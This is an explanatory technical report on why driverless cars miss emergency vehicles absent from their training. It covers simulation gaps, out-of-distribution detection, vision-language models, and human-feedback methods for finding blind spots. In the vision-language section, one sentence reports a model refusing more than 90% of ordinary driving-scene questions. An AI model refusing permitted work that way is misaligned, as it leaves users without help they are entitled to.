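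If a car's training data contains only four ambulances, giving those examples a large weight corrects how much they count but adds no variety. If all four were white and came from behind, the car might not yield to a yellow one at a junction.

### Features that a car senses but ignores

A car with a microphone may still learn nothing about sirens if they don't matter in its training. In a 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine a car that learns in simulation to pay attention to its lane and the distance to nearby vehicles. It learns to ignore the colour of trees, which it can safely do on the road, but it also ignores the features that mark an ambulance, because they didn't matter in simulation either.

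A very simple learning program shows how this happens. It estimates the value of driving on as

value = a + b × siren

where "siren" is 1 if the microphone detects a siren and 0 if it does not. After each encounter, the program compares its estimate with the reward it received. It then changes b by the error, multiplied by a small learning rate and by the value of "siren". In a simulator without sirens that value is always 0, so the change is always 0 as well. After a million encounters, b is exactly what it was at the start.

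If b started at 0, the car will ignore a real siren. Neural networks usually start with small random numbers instead, so the car might slow down, speed up or do nothing when it first encounters a real siren, and you couldn't tell which from its behaviour in simulation.

Suppose instead that the simulator has sirens, perhaps as background noise, but they never affect the reward. "Siren" is then sometimes 1, but driving on earns just as much reward as when it is 0, so the program gradually moves b towards 0. The car has learned that sirens don't matter and will have to unlearn this later.

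A car can also ignore a useful feature because another seems to provide the same information. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe an agent that measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor and ignores the less informative camera. This does no harm as long as the two sensors give consistent information. But if every simulated ambulance on call were speeding, a car could learn to yield to fast vehicles and ignore the siren. It would then fail to yield to an ambulance stuck behind it in slow traffic.

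New training examples can correct all these errors if the car has a sensor that detects sirens. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 now involves a siren, and driving on in that case carries a penalty of 100. The program's estimates settle at a = 0 and b = −100, so driving on scores 0 without a siren and −100 with one. A needless stop scores −1, so the car drives on when it detects no siren and stops when it detects one.

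Without a microphone, "siren" would be 0 in every encounter, so b would never change. The same examples would only move a to −0.1, the average over all encounters, and driving on would still score higher than stopping. For a car that does have a microphone, the difficulty is finding out which signals it ignores. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do this with human demonstrations.

### Adding emergency vehicles to the simulator

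The direct way to close the content gap is to put active emergency vehicles in the simulator. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests built on it, include a scenario in which the car must yield to an emergency vehicle. A policy that learns to yield in simulation may still fail to recognise a real ambulance, because the appearance gap remains.

A car can get a high overall test score even if it never yields to emergency vehicles. If yielding is one of 40 equally weighted scenarios, a car that always fails it loses only 2.5% of its score. Testers should therefore report yielding separately. They should also include ambulances with their lights and siren off, because otherwise a car that pulled over for every ambulance would pass.

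If every simulated ambulance in training is responding to an emergency, the car can learn to yield to any vehicle with that shape. To prevent this, designers need pairs of scenes that show the same ambulance responding to an emergency in one and not in the other. Adding unmarked police cars and tow trucks with amber lights would keep the car from learning other shortcuts.

Designers will also want many more ambulances in simulation than on the road, so that the car learns quickly. This creates a label shift, which they can correct because the simulator now contains both kinds of case. Suppose 1 simulated encounter in 10 involves an active emergency vehicle, compared with 1 in 1,000 on the road. When the trained detector outputs a 50% probability, the true probability on the road is only about 0.9%, just below the 1% or so at which stopping becomes worthwhile under the assumed penalties. Without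 the correction, the car would stop at an output of 1%, when the true probability is less than 1 in 10,000.

The other road users are harder to simulate accurately. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow fixed patterns with a few basic reactions, and that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. If simulated drivers always pull over at once, the car may learn to rely on a gap at the kerb that real drivers would not leave.

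### Domain randomisation and domain adaptation

Domain randomisation is a common way to deal with differences in appearance between simulation and the road. Designers randomly vary the simulator's textures, lighting, object positions and camera settings so that the driving policy does not depend on any one version. For an ambulance, they could vary the paint, lettering, flash pattern and siren tone. Da and colleagues report that too much variation can make training unstable, so some researchers start with an easy simulator and increase the variation as the policy improves.

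Randomisation has helped real robots. Da and colleagues describe a robotic system that learned to push, move and pick up objects despite large changes in lighting and texture. Aljalbout and colleagues mention drones that trained in simulation and beat human champions in races. These examples show that policies learned in simulation can work in reality. But the simulator already included the objects and the race course, so the robots did not have to deal with an entirely new kind of thing.

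Without ambulances in the simulator, randomisation could even make a car worse at recognising them. The method teaches a driving policy to ignore whatever varies without affecting the reward. If designers randomly change the paint of ordinary vehicles and add coloured lights to them, the car will learn to ignore paint and lights, including flashing lights, about which it had previously learned nothing. Designers should therefore add active emergency vehicles, with a penalty for blocking them, before they randomise these features.

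Domain adaptation carries a similar risk. It trains a network so that features from simulated and real data have similar distributions. This reduces the appearance gap when both datasets contain the same things. If only the real data contain ambulances, the network may have to make their features resemble those of something in the simulator, most likely a large white van.

### Scenes from world models

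A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene is likely to continue, and can generate new scenes. Waymo's February 2026 simulator works this way. Engineers could use such a simulator to generate a fire engine approaching through fog, or the same junction with and without an ambulance answering an emergency call.

World models can help with both gaps. They can generate rare scenes on request, and their images may look more realistic than hand-built graphics because the models learn from real recordings. But they are less reliable on details that were rare in those recordings. A generated ambulance may look convincing in a single frame but flash at the wrong rate, or its lamps may change colour from one frame to the next. A car trained on such scenes could learn a flash pattern that no real ambulance has. Waymo described camera and lidar output, so engineers would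 have to add a matching siren separately.

The closest measured evidence is from the PaniCar study, which used a simpler method, artificial flashes. Retraining one detector on these flashes made it clearly more confident on real videos of emergency vehicles, but the study did not test whether a car would yield to those vehicles.

### Simulated sirens

Designers can also simulate a siren by taking a recording, calculating its loudness, delay and Doppler shift at each microphone, and adding traffic noise. This closes the content gap for sound, and designers know exactly where the siren is, which they don't with AudioSet's clips.

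The appearance gap is harder to close. A simple calculation of a siren's sound leaves out echoes, wind and the effect of the car's own body. Online recordings include echoes from the place where they were made, so a clip from a narrow street would sound wrong on a simulated open road. Baidu's researchers avoided these problems by recording a real siren from moving cars, but that limited them to the streets and sirens they used.

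### Measuring a gain on real roads

No published study appears to compare how often driverless cars yield to emergency vehicles on real roads before and after any of these changes to their training. One reason may be that the comparison would take so many encounters. Suppose a new version of the software halves the rate of failures to yield, from 5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with a standard statistical test, a company would need about 900 encounters with active emergency vehicles for each version. If 1 in 1,000 encounters involves an active emergency vehicle, each version would need about 900,000 encounters with vehicles of any kind. A large fleet could collect these, but a small developer would have to arrange tests with real ambulances on a closed road. Such tests would also let it repeat the same approach with the siren on and off, which ordinary traffic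 rarely allows.

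## Why the car stays confident, and what out-of-distribution detection can do

A driverless car may mistake an ambulance for a truck with high confidence. One reason is that a car trained in a simulator without ambulances has, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues put it, no knowledge of the mismatch between simulator and road, so its confidence in its actions is as high on the road as it was in simulation.

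Perception software can be overconfident for another reason, which has to do with how a classifier calculates its scores.

### Scores that must add up to 100%

Many classifiers first calculate a raw score, called a logit, for each class they know. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into shares:

share of class i = e^(logit of i) / Σ e^(logit of j)

where the sum covers every known class. The shares always add up to 100%, and none of them is reserved for "something else". If the classifier has no class for ambulances, it has to divide the whole 100% among cars, trucks and the other classes it knows. The logits below are invented.

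| Vehicle | Truck logit | Car logit | Bus logit | Pedestrian logit | Softmax share for truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 93.6% |
| Ambulance | 6 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 93.6% |

The ambulance fits every class less well than the truck does. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in both rows. The 93.6% means that "truck" fits much better than "car", "bus" or "pedestrian". It does not measure how closely the vehicle resembles the trucks in the training data.

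Some detectors score each class separately, so an object can score low in every class. But an ambulance has the wheels and boxy body of a truck, so it can still score highly as one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) warned that even the best lidar detectors of the time could make high-confidence predictions for inputs unlike their training data.

### Noise and lack of data

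A classifier can be uncertain because its data are noisy or because it has too few relevant examples. A vehicle 150 metres away in fog may return only five lidar points, which fit a car and a van equally well. More training would not reduce that uncertainty, though a better sensor might. But if a network has never trained on ambulances, more examples could make it less uncertain about them.

Softmax shares can reflect the first kind of uncertainty, for instance by giving the vehicle in the fog 50% for each class, but they are a poor guide to the second. The ambulance in the table gets 93.6% for "truck" even though the classifier's training data contained no ambulances.

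Engineers can try to separate the two by training several networks and comparing their answers. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p × log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. The part that comes from disagreement is

disagreement = H(average answer) − average H(individual answers)

If two networks both assign 50% to truck and 50% to bus, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and none of it comes from disagreement, which suggests noise. If one assigns 90% to truck and the other 90% to bus, their average is also 50:50, so the total is still 1 bit. But each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement, which suggests a lack of data.

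The kind of uncertainty also depends on the sensors. A car that cannot detect lamps or sirens may be unable to tell whether a large white vehicle is responding to an emergency, however many examples it has seen, while a car that can detect them may only need more examples.

### Four ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the data a system was trained on. OOD detection scores how different an input is from that data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar objects raise no alarm.

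The simplest methods use the classifier's output. One raises an alarm if the largest softmax share is low, which fails for the ambulance in the table. Two others keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The first uses the largest logit, which is 10 for the truck and 6 for the ambulance. The second, the energy score, combines all the logits as log Σ e^logit and gives 10.07 for the truck and 6.07 for the ambulance.

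Other methods measure distance in feature space. Before a network assigns an object a class, it represents the object as a list of numbers called features. The software records where familiar objects lie in this space and how much they vary, then measures how far a new object is from them. In a simplified example, vans in the training data might typically vary by 1 metre in length and 0.1 metres in height. An ambulance half a metre longer and half a metre taller than the average van is 0.5 typical deviations away in length but 5 in height. The Mahalanobis distance combines the two, here as √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5.

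A third approach is to look for disagreement among several networks trained from different starting points. They have learned to give the same answers for familiar objects, but nothing in training makes them agree about unfamiliar ones. However, if every large, boxy vehicle in their training data was a truck, they may all confidently label an ambulance as a truck. Running several networks also takes more computing power than running one.

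Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild familiar things well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. But the difference may be small for an ambulance. If the lamps cover 2% of the image and the network rebuilds the ambulance as a white van without them, the rest of the image may match almost perfectly.

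### Why an ambulance is a difficult case

Researchers call an input near-OOD if it resembles something in the training data and far-OOD if it does not. For a network trained on ordinary traffic, a sofa in the road is far-OOD. An ambulance built on a van chassis is near-OOD, and an unmarked police car is nearer still. If the training data include inactive ambulances, an active one differs only in having its lamps and siren on.

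A detector sensitive enough to notice an ambulance may also flag harmless variations. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, describe their detector wrongly marking a mail delivery truck as unknown. They considered the mistake understandable because the truck looked different from other trucks.

Familiar vehicles can also form an unfamiliar scene. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated drivers making way for an emergency vehicle and the emergency vehicle passing through red lights and stop signs. They tested seven learned programs that predict where vehicles will go. The best program's predictions for the next five seconds were off by 1.88 metres on average, compared with 1.44 metres when assuming that every vehicle would keep its present speed and direction. The programs had trained on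 other data, so the emergency may not explain the whole difference. An OOD detector that checks one object at a time could miss such a scene, because most of the objects in it are ordinary cars.

### Results on driving data

Kösel and colleagues used the nuScenes dataset to build a test that includes emergency vehicles. They took nine kinds of object that the dataset's standard detection test leaves out, such as ambulances and police cars, and treated them as unknown. They also removed every training scene that contained any of these objects, which reduced the training data by about 35%.

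Only 103 of the 4,513 unknown boxes show emergency vehicles. Of these, 73 show police cars and 30 show ambulances, though the ambulance boxes could all show the same vehicle. Almost three quarters of the 4,513 boxes show things that people push or pull.

In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) used this test for a method that compares objects detected by lidar with text. They started with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then trained a small additional network to match each object's lidar features with CLIP's representation of a sentence such as "This object is a truck". In use, the software compares each object with stored sentences for the known classes and flags the object if none fits well.

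The table gives the share of unknown objects that each method accepted as known when set to accept 95% of known objects. The two columns are for two versions of the same lidar detector, one dividing space into small boxes (voxels) and the other into vertical columns (pillars).

| Method | Unknown objects accepted, voxel version | Unknown objects accepted, pillar version |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 63.0% | 70.5% |
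| Largest softmax share | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Largest logit | 55.9% | 66.9% |
| Energy score | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Network trained on rescaled objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| Comparison with text | 37.3% | 38.8% |

Even the best methods missed more than a third of the unknown objects. The largest logit and the energy score did worse than softmax, even though they keep information that softmax discards. This may be because a distant or half-hidden car also has low logits.

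The network in the fifth row, from the 2024 study, learned to recognise unknown objects from familiar ones that the researchers had stretched or shrunk. It did well with only one version of the detector, and Kösel and colleagues attribute this partly to the many unknown objects in the test that were small, unlike an ambulance.

Neither study gives a separate result for emergency vehicles. These vehicles account for 2.3% of the unknown boxes, so missing all of them instead of none would worsen a method's overall result by only about 2 percentage points. Because the methods use lidar alone, they could at best detect an ambulance's unusual shape, not whether it was responding to a call.

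*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.5% on STU, another lidar test, compared with 90% to 91% for the text method on nuScenes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown example gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen known one. The new method's average precision, which depends on how many alarms are correct, was 74.2%. A simpler training method in the same study had an AUROC of 94.5% but an average precision of only 2.1%. When unknown things are rare, a detector can rank them well and still raise mostly false alarms. These figures cover all unknown objects together, with no separate result for emergency vehicles.

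### Alarms about things that do not matter

State aliasing also limits out-of-distribution detectors. If an ambulance on call and a white van produce the same sensor readings, the detector gives them the same alarm score.

If the sensors record a difference that the perception network later discards, a detector that works on an earlier stage of the network might still find it. Kösel and colleagues tried this with their 2024 method. The method wrongly accepted 56.4% of unknown objects as known when it used the earliest layers, compared with 37.0% when it used the last layer they tested. They explain that later layers contain more information about what an object is. Moving the detector to an earlier stage may therefore preserve a detail but make detection worse overall.

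Most unfamiliar things also have no bearing on how a car should drive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in 2019 that methods that only look for differences from simulation would find blind spots with low precision. They tested a related problem in a simple highway game. The trees were green in the simulator but red in the version representing the real world, which also contained ambulances. When the researchers let their software use every feature, it treated red trees as a sign of danger and, because every situation had red trees, always handed control to the human. The full method avoided this by first discarding features that did not help predict what a human driver did.

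Engineers can try to detect danger instead of novelty. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to label objects as harmful or harmless, whatever they are. An object counts as harmful if it overlaps a zone in front of the car. The zone's length in metres is twice the car's speed in metres per second, plus a minimum safe distance. This suits a fallen mattress, which the car might hit, but a car must also yield to vehicles it would never hit. An ambulance coming up from behind counts as harmless, as does everything else outside the front camera's view.

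### How often an alarm is right

If 1 encounter in 1,000 involves an active emergency vehicle and the car's ordinary software recognises nine out of ten of them, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has 1 relevant case left to catch in every 10,000 encounters. Assume that it raises an alarm in 95% of these cases and in 5% of all other encounters. That is far better than the nuScenes results, where the hit rate was about 63% at best with a 5% false alarm rate.

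| | Encounters | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases | 100 | 95 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, about 1 in 500. Raising the hit rate to 100% would add just five correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

Waymo's recordings show how rare difficult scenes are. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving for them, using fixed rules and AI models that can interpret images. The search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. "Special vehicles" was only one of 11 categories. A success rate of 30% is far better than 1 in 500, but the search had an easier task because engineers had defined in advance what kinds of scene to look for, whereas an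 OOD detector has to react to things nobody has listed.

### Using alarms to trigger caution

A false alarm matters little if the car's response to it causes little disruption. The car could slow slightly and keep to the right whenever it detected something unfamiliar, without having to identify it.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the earlier invented example, a failure to yield did 100 units of harm and a needless stop did 1. After an alarm, the probability of a relevant case is about 0.19%, so driving on does 0.19 units of harm on average and stopping does almost 1. The car should therefore not stop. But if slowing slightly does 0.05 units of harm and prevents half of the harm in a relevant case, it prevents an average of 0.095 units per alarm, which is more than it causes. A full stop would do less harm than driving on only if the false alarm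 rate fell below about 0.95%.

The car would still slow down in one encounter out of 20. In city traffic that could happen every few minutes, so the assumed penalty of 0.05 units may be too low.

The calculation also assumes that the cautious response helps when the alarm is right, but a car that stops in its lane may block the ambulance. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, an ambulance behind the car gets through sooner if the car drives on to the next gap. If the car is designed to stop there instead, a better detector would make it block ambulances more often.

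An alarm that only marks something as unfamiliar does not distinguish a fallen mattress ahead, for which the car should brake, from an ambulance behind, for which it should make room. A sensible default would be to slow gradually, stay out of junctions and keep enough space ahead to move aside. The car could also ask a person for help, if they can answer in time.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from large collections of images and text, and can answer questions about a picture or find things from a description. These collections contain many photographs of ambulances, so the model may recognise a vehicle that is missing from a driving dataset. Engineers can ask it whether a picture shows an ambulance with its lights on.

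*FOMO-3D* (2026) includes an example of this from nuScenes. A lidar-only detector labelled an emergency vehicle as a car, while OWL, a vision-language detector that used the camera image, labelled it correctly. The paper's combined system then lost the correct label. This was a single scene, but it shows that adding a model that recognises emergency vehicles is not enough if later software can override its label.

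*SemLT3D* (2026) describes a way to use such a model during training instead. It transfers the model's knowledge to a camera-only detector, to help with rare classes such as emergency vehicles and with classes that look alike. The car should then not need to run the larger model on the road.

Broad training does not guarantee that a model will detect rare objects well. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested GroundingDINO on nuImages, the still images from the nuScenes project, without training it on them first. Its average precision was 17.3% for the most common classes and 3.7% for the rarest. Newer models may do better.

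Recognising an ambulance is also only part of understanding the scene. Zhu and colleagues gave five vision-language models 105 simulated videos and asked whether each showed normal traffic, a near miss or a collision. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest accuracy, 70.5%, but judging from its scores, it labelled every video "normal". No model identified all three kinds of event. The camera was on the emergency vehicle, so the test did not measure whether a car would recognise one approaching.

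Some vision-language models answer questions about driving without relying on the picture. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions about road images, then repeated the questions with a blank image. The models still gave confident driving decisions. With the real images, the best model answered 78.3% of questions about bad weather correctly. SmolVLM correctly answered 85.8% of the bad-weather questions whose answer was "no", but only 43.8% of those whose answer was "yes". If it had a similar bias on the question "Is an ambulance approaching?", it would miss more than half of approaching ambulances.

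The questions were about weather and junctions, not emergency vehicles. The best model correctly answered 74.5% of the "yes" questions and 81.5% of the "no" questions. If it recognised active emergency vehicles equally well, and 1 encounter in 1,000 involved one, only about 1 in 250 of its alarms would be right. A vision-language model therefore has the same base-rate problem as an OOD detector, unless its false alarm rate is very low.

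The models in both tests were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger models may well do better. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) compared more than 25 models on sequences of driving images. The best, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 57%, not far below the human score of 62.5%. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused to answer more than 90% of the time, and a car could not rely on a model that might do the same when an ambulance approached.

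Response time is a further obstacle. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four leading general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past halfway. The course had no emergency vehicles, but on a road, an ambulance gaining on the car at 10 metres per second would come 30 metres closer if a model took three seconds to respond.

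Delay matters much less when engineers use these models to search recorded drives for ambulances, as Waymo did for other rare scenes. People can check the results before using them for training, and a wrong answer wastes a reviewer's time instead of blocking a street.

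## Using human feedback to find the situations a car gets wrong

A person watching a driverless car can show when it should have acted differently, whereas an out-of-distribution detector can only flag something unfamiliar. If the car drives on in front of an ambulance with its siren on and the person takes the wheel, the takeover is evidence that driving on was wrong there. The method that Ramakrishnan and colleagues published in 2018 uses such evidence to identify likely blind spots, situations in which the car's learned action is sometimes unacceptable. The car keeps its driving policy and requests help from a person when it reaches one of them.

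### Corrections and demonstrations

The car starts with a policy it learned in simulation. An overseer who can see the real situation (the oracle in the formal definition) then gives feedback in one of two ways.

With corrections, the car drives and the overseer steps in when the car is about to do something unacceptable. The situation gets the label "unacceptable" if the overseer steps in and "acceptable" if not. With demonstrations, the overseer drives while the software works out what it would have done. The software records "acceptable" if its action matches the overseer's and "unacceptable" if it differs.

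Demonstrations are easier to collect because nobody has to monitor the car constantly, but a mismatch between the overseer's action and the car's choice may not mean the car was wrong. The overseer may have changed lanes where staying put would have been just as good. The researchers therefore also tried reviewed demonstrations, in which the overseer looks again at each mismatch and judges whether the car's choice would have been acceptable.

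The software stores each label under its own description of the situation, so one description can collect contradictory labels. In the example from MIT News, a driverless car has often cruised beside a large car without the overseer objecting. Then an ambulance, which the software cannot distinguish from a large car, appears in the same position, and the overseer objects. The software now has a record of a mistake in that situation but not of its cause.

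### Why a majority vote fails

Settling contradictory labels by majority vote can hide a rare failure. If nine labels in ten are "acceptable", the vote marks the situation as safe, and the car goes on obstructing an ambulance in one visit out of ten. More feedback makes this worse, because the chance that most visits involve an ambulance shrinks as visits accumulate. With 20 visits, it is already less than one in a million.

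Treating a single "unacceptable" label as proof of a blind spot avoids this problem, at least when the overseer judges the car's action directly. But the overseer has to be watching when an ambulance appears. If 1 visit in 10 involves an ambulance on call, the chance that 20 visits include none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The table repeats this calculation for cases where ambulances are rarer.

| Visits that involve an ambulance on call | Chance that 20 visits include none | Visits needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
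|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

The visit counts in the table are for one situation as the car represents it. A car that distinguishes a thousand situations would need about 3 million visits to reach the figure in the last row for all of them, even if it met each one equally often. A long run of "acceptable" labels shows only that a situation is probably safe, and the probability depends on how often a blind spot produces an "unacceptable" label.

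### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated that probability with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for combining the judgements of unreliable observers. It needs no correct answers to learn from. It starts by treating the share of "unacceptable" labels in each situation as the probability that the situation is a blind spot, and then repeats two steps:

1. From the current probabilities, it estimates what share of all situations are blind spots, how often blind spots receive an "unacceptable" label, and how often safe situations do.
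2. From those three rates, it recalculates the probability that each situation is a blind spot.

It stops when the numbers settle. Suppose the labels come from demonstrations, and the algorithm has estimated that 20% of situations are blind spots. It has also estimated that the car's action differs from the overseer's in 40% of visits to blind spots and 10% of visits to safe situations. For a situation with k mismatches in n visits, the second step gives

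P(blind spot) = 0.2 × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (0.2 × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 0.8 × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ)

| Mismatches in 10 visits | Majority vote | Probability of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe | 13.5% |
| 3 | Safe | 48% |
| 4 | Safe | 85% |

For corrections, the researchers set one rate to zero in advance, because a safe situation should never receive an "unacceptable" label. A single such label therefore raises the probability of a blind spot to 100%. If a blind spot receives the label on 10% of visits and the other numbers stay the same, 20 visits without a correction lower the probability from 20% to about 3%.

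The algorithm uses one set of rates for every situation, which is a weakness on the road. If most blind spots show up once in ten visits, the algorithm will treat 20 visits without a problem as good evidence that any situation is safe. But 20 such visits are almost no evidence of safety in a situation where an ambulance appears once in a thousand visits.

### From visited situations to new ones

The overseer can't supervise the car in every situation, so the software has to generalise. It trains a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from the car's own features whether a situation is a blind spot. If corrections cluster around large white vehicles 30 metres behind, the forest will probably also flag one 40 metres behind.

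Because blind spots are rare, a forest could score well by labelling every situation safe. The researchers repeated the blind-spot examples in training until both classes were equally common. This makes the forest raise too many alarms, so they held back 30% of the data and used it to choose an alarm threshold at which the share of situations flagged matched the share of blind spots in the training data. In use, the car follows its policy until the forest's output passes the threshold, and then the overseer tells it what to do.

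### Results in two video games

The researchers tested the method with a simulated overseer in Catcher, the falling-fruit game in which the agent can't tell good fruit from bad, and in a version of FlappyBird. The overseer was either strict, accepting only the best action, or lenient, objecting only to serious mistakes. The table gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) for finding blind spots in Catcher situations that the feedback had not covered.

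| Feedback | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations, overseer judges the agent's action | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Random situations, agent compares its action with the overseer's | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Random feedback worked best because it covered the whole game evenly. But nobody can place a real car in random traffic situations, so the last three rows are more relevant to driving. With a lenient overseer, corrections did much better than demonstrations because they came from places the agent went. A skilled player moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations contain almost nothing about what to do close to it.

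In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and learns in training to fly high on the approach. In the test version, some pipes are copper, which the agent can't detect, and flying high near those costs 100 points. These are the results with the lenient overseer:

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of the time it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never | −316.2 | 0% |
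| After corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| After demonstrations | −186.5 | 23% |
| After reviewed demonstrations | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking for help and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. It still lost heavily, partly because the threshold for asking gave a needless question the same weight as a missed blind spot. A developer more concerned about missed ambulances could lower the threshold and accept more questions.

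Reviewing the demonstrations removed false labels, but it made the agent do worse than if it had never asked. Without a review, the agent treated every difference from the overseer as a danger and asked early, while it was in a safe place. The review correctly marked many of those early situations as safe, so the agent stopped asking there and flew high. It then reached the dangerous region, where the overseer had never been and the agent had no labels.

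This explains why the agent rarely asked in time, but not why it scored lower than an agent that never asked. The rewards are reported without margins of error, so the lower score may be due to chance.

The equivalent on the road would be a driver who hears a siren early and drifts to the right long before the ambulance arrives. Reviewing this later, the driver might agree that staying in the lane was still fine at that distance. The car would then learn nothing about what to do when the ambulance is right behind it.

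### Imperfect overseers and missing labels

The 2018 experiments assumed that the overseer always demonstrated the best action and that the agent had learned the best policy for its simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped both assumptions in their 2020 paper. The table shows results in Catcher after 50,000 labels from demonstrations.

| Overseer's actions | Agent's policy in simulation | F1, unseen situations | Reward | Time asking |
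|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Best | 0.26 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Any acceptable | Best | 0.40 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best | Imperfect | 0.33 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Any acceptable | Imperfect | 0.30 | 17.7 | 9% |

An overseer who varied between acceptable actions made blind spots easier to find. With a perfect overseer, there were no mismatches in the half of the game that matched the simulator, and the algorithm wrongly classified only this half as safe. Variation spread mismatches over all the safe situations, so the blind spots stood out because they had more mismatches.

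The agent that was best at finding blind spots earned the lowest reward because it underestimated how common they were and set its threshold for flagging them too high. The agent with the highest reward asked for help half the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that performance improved when they relaxed both assumptions together, but the last row of their results table shows fewer questions and a reward well below that in the row above.

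An overseer who steps in early keeps the agent out of the worst situations, so the agent never gets labels for them. To fill this gap, the software in the 2020 paper estimates which situations tend to follow which and copies each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward. If an overseer took the wheel with an ambulance 50 metres behind, the software would also label the situations at 40 and 30 metres unacceptable. Copying labels forward improved rewards in both games, at the risk of mislabelling some safe situations. Adding corrections to a small set of demonstrations also helped.

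### Ignored features and human mistakes

The 2019 paper considers a car that can detect ambulances but learned in simulation to ignore them. It also drops the assumption that the human is always right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict a human driver's actions from everything the car can sense. They kept the features that improved the prediction and that the car was not already using. For example, if the human moves over whenever the "ambulance in this lane" feature is on, the software identifies that feature.

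Next, the software compares the human's actions with the car's. If they differ while a recovered feature is present, it treats the difference as a sign of a blind spot in the car. If no such feature is present, it treats the difference as human error. To find the human's own blind spots, it uses the simulator to calculate how much worse the human's predicted action would be than the car's.

Two random forests then estimate the probability of a blind spot, one for the car and one for the human. The car drives unless its probability is higher than the human's.

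One of the two tests was the highway game in which the trees changed colour and ambulances appeared only after training. The simulated human drove badly near trucks. Sharing control between the car and the simulated human earned far more reward than leaving either in charge, and almost as much as an ideal hand-off rule trained in the final environment. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact figures. Rewards fell as ambulances became more common, because sometimes neither driver had a safe move.

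The hand-off rule gives control to whichever driver, car or human, is less likely to have a blind spot. If the probability is 60% for the car and 70% for the human, the car drives, although it will probably make a mistake. The researchers excluded situations in which both have blind spots, and control passed between the car and the human instantly.

More importantly, the game gave the agent 27 features describing the nearest ambulance in each lane, which amounts to a perfect ambulance detector. The researchers note that with a noisy feature that picked up 30% of ambulances, their model could learn to hand over in those cases. It would presumably miss most of the other 70%, and a car without suitable sensors might do even worse.

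### Separating blind spots from carelessness

A map of blind spots doesn't show engineers what to fix. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) tried to infer the cause of errors from behaviour. For every possible set of features that the driver, human or machine, might be unable to observe, their model calculates how likely the recorded actions would be if the driver missed those features but otherwise acted correctly, apart from occasional random slips.

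Consistent errors suggest that the car can't observe some relevant feature of the situation. A car that yields to none of 20 ambulances probably has no information about sirens, while one that yields to 17 may just be unreliable.

In a test on a simple grid, a colour-blind agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. After 100 observations, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could observe position but not colour. It was much worse at estimating random error, where its best estimate was 40% and the true rate was 10%. The researchers also had people prepare dishes from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar looked identical, and reported that the model could infer this blind spot too.

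To use the model, engineers must already know every feature that matters and the best action in each situation. The model also can't distinguish between the two faults in the original ambulance example, because a car with no microphone and a car that has learned to ignore its microphone would behave identically. Engineers would still have to compare the sensor recordings.

### What the method assumes about people and traffic

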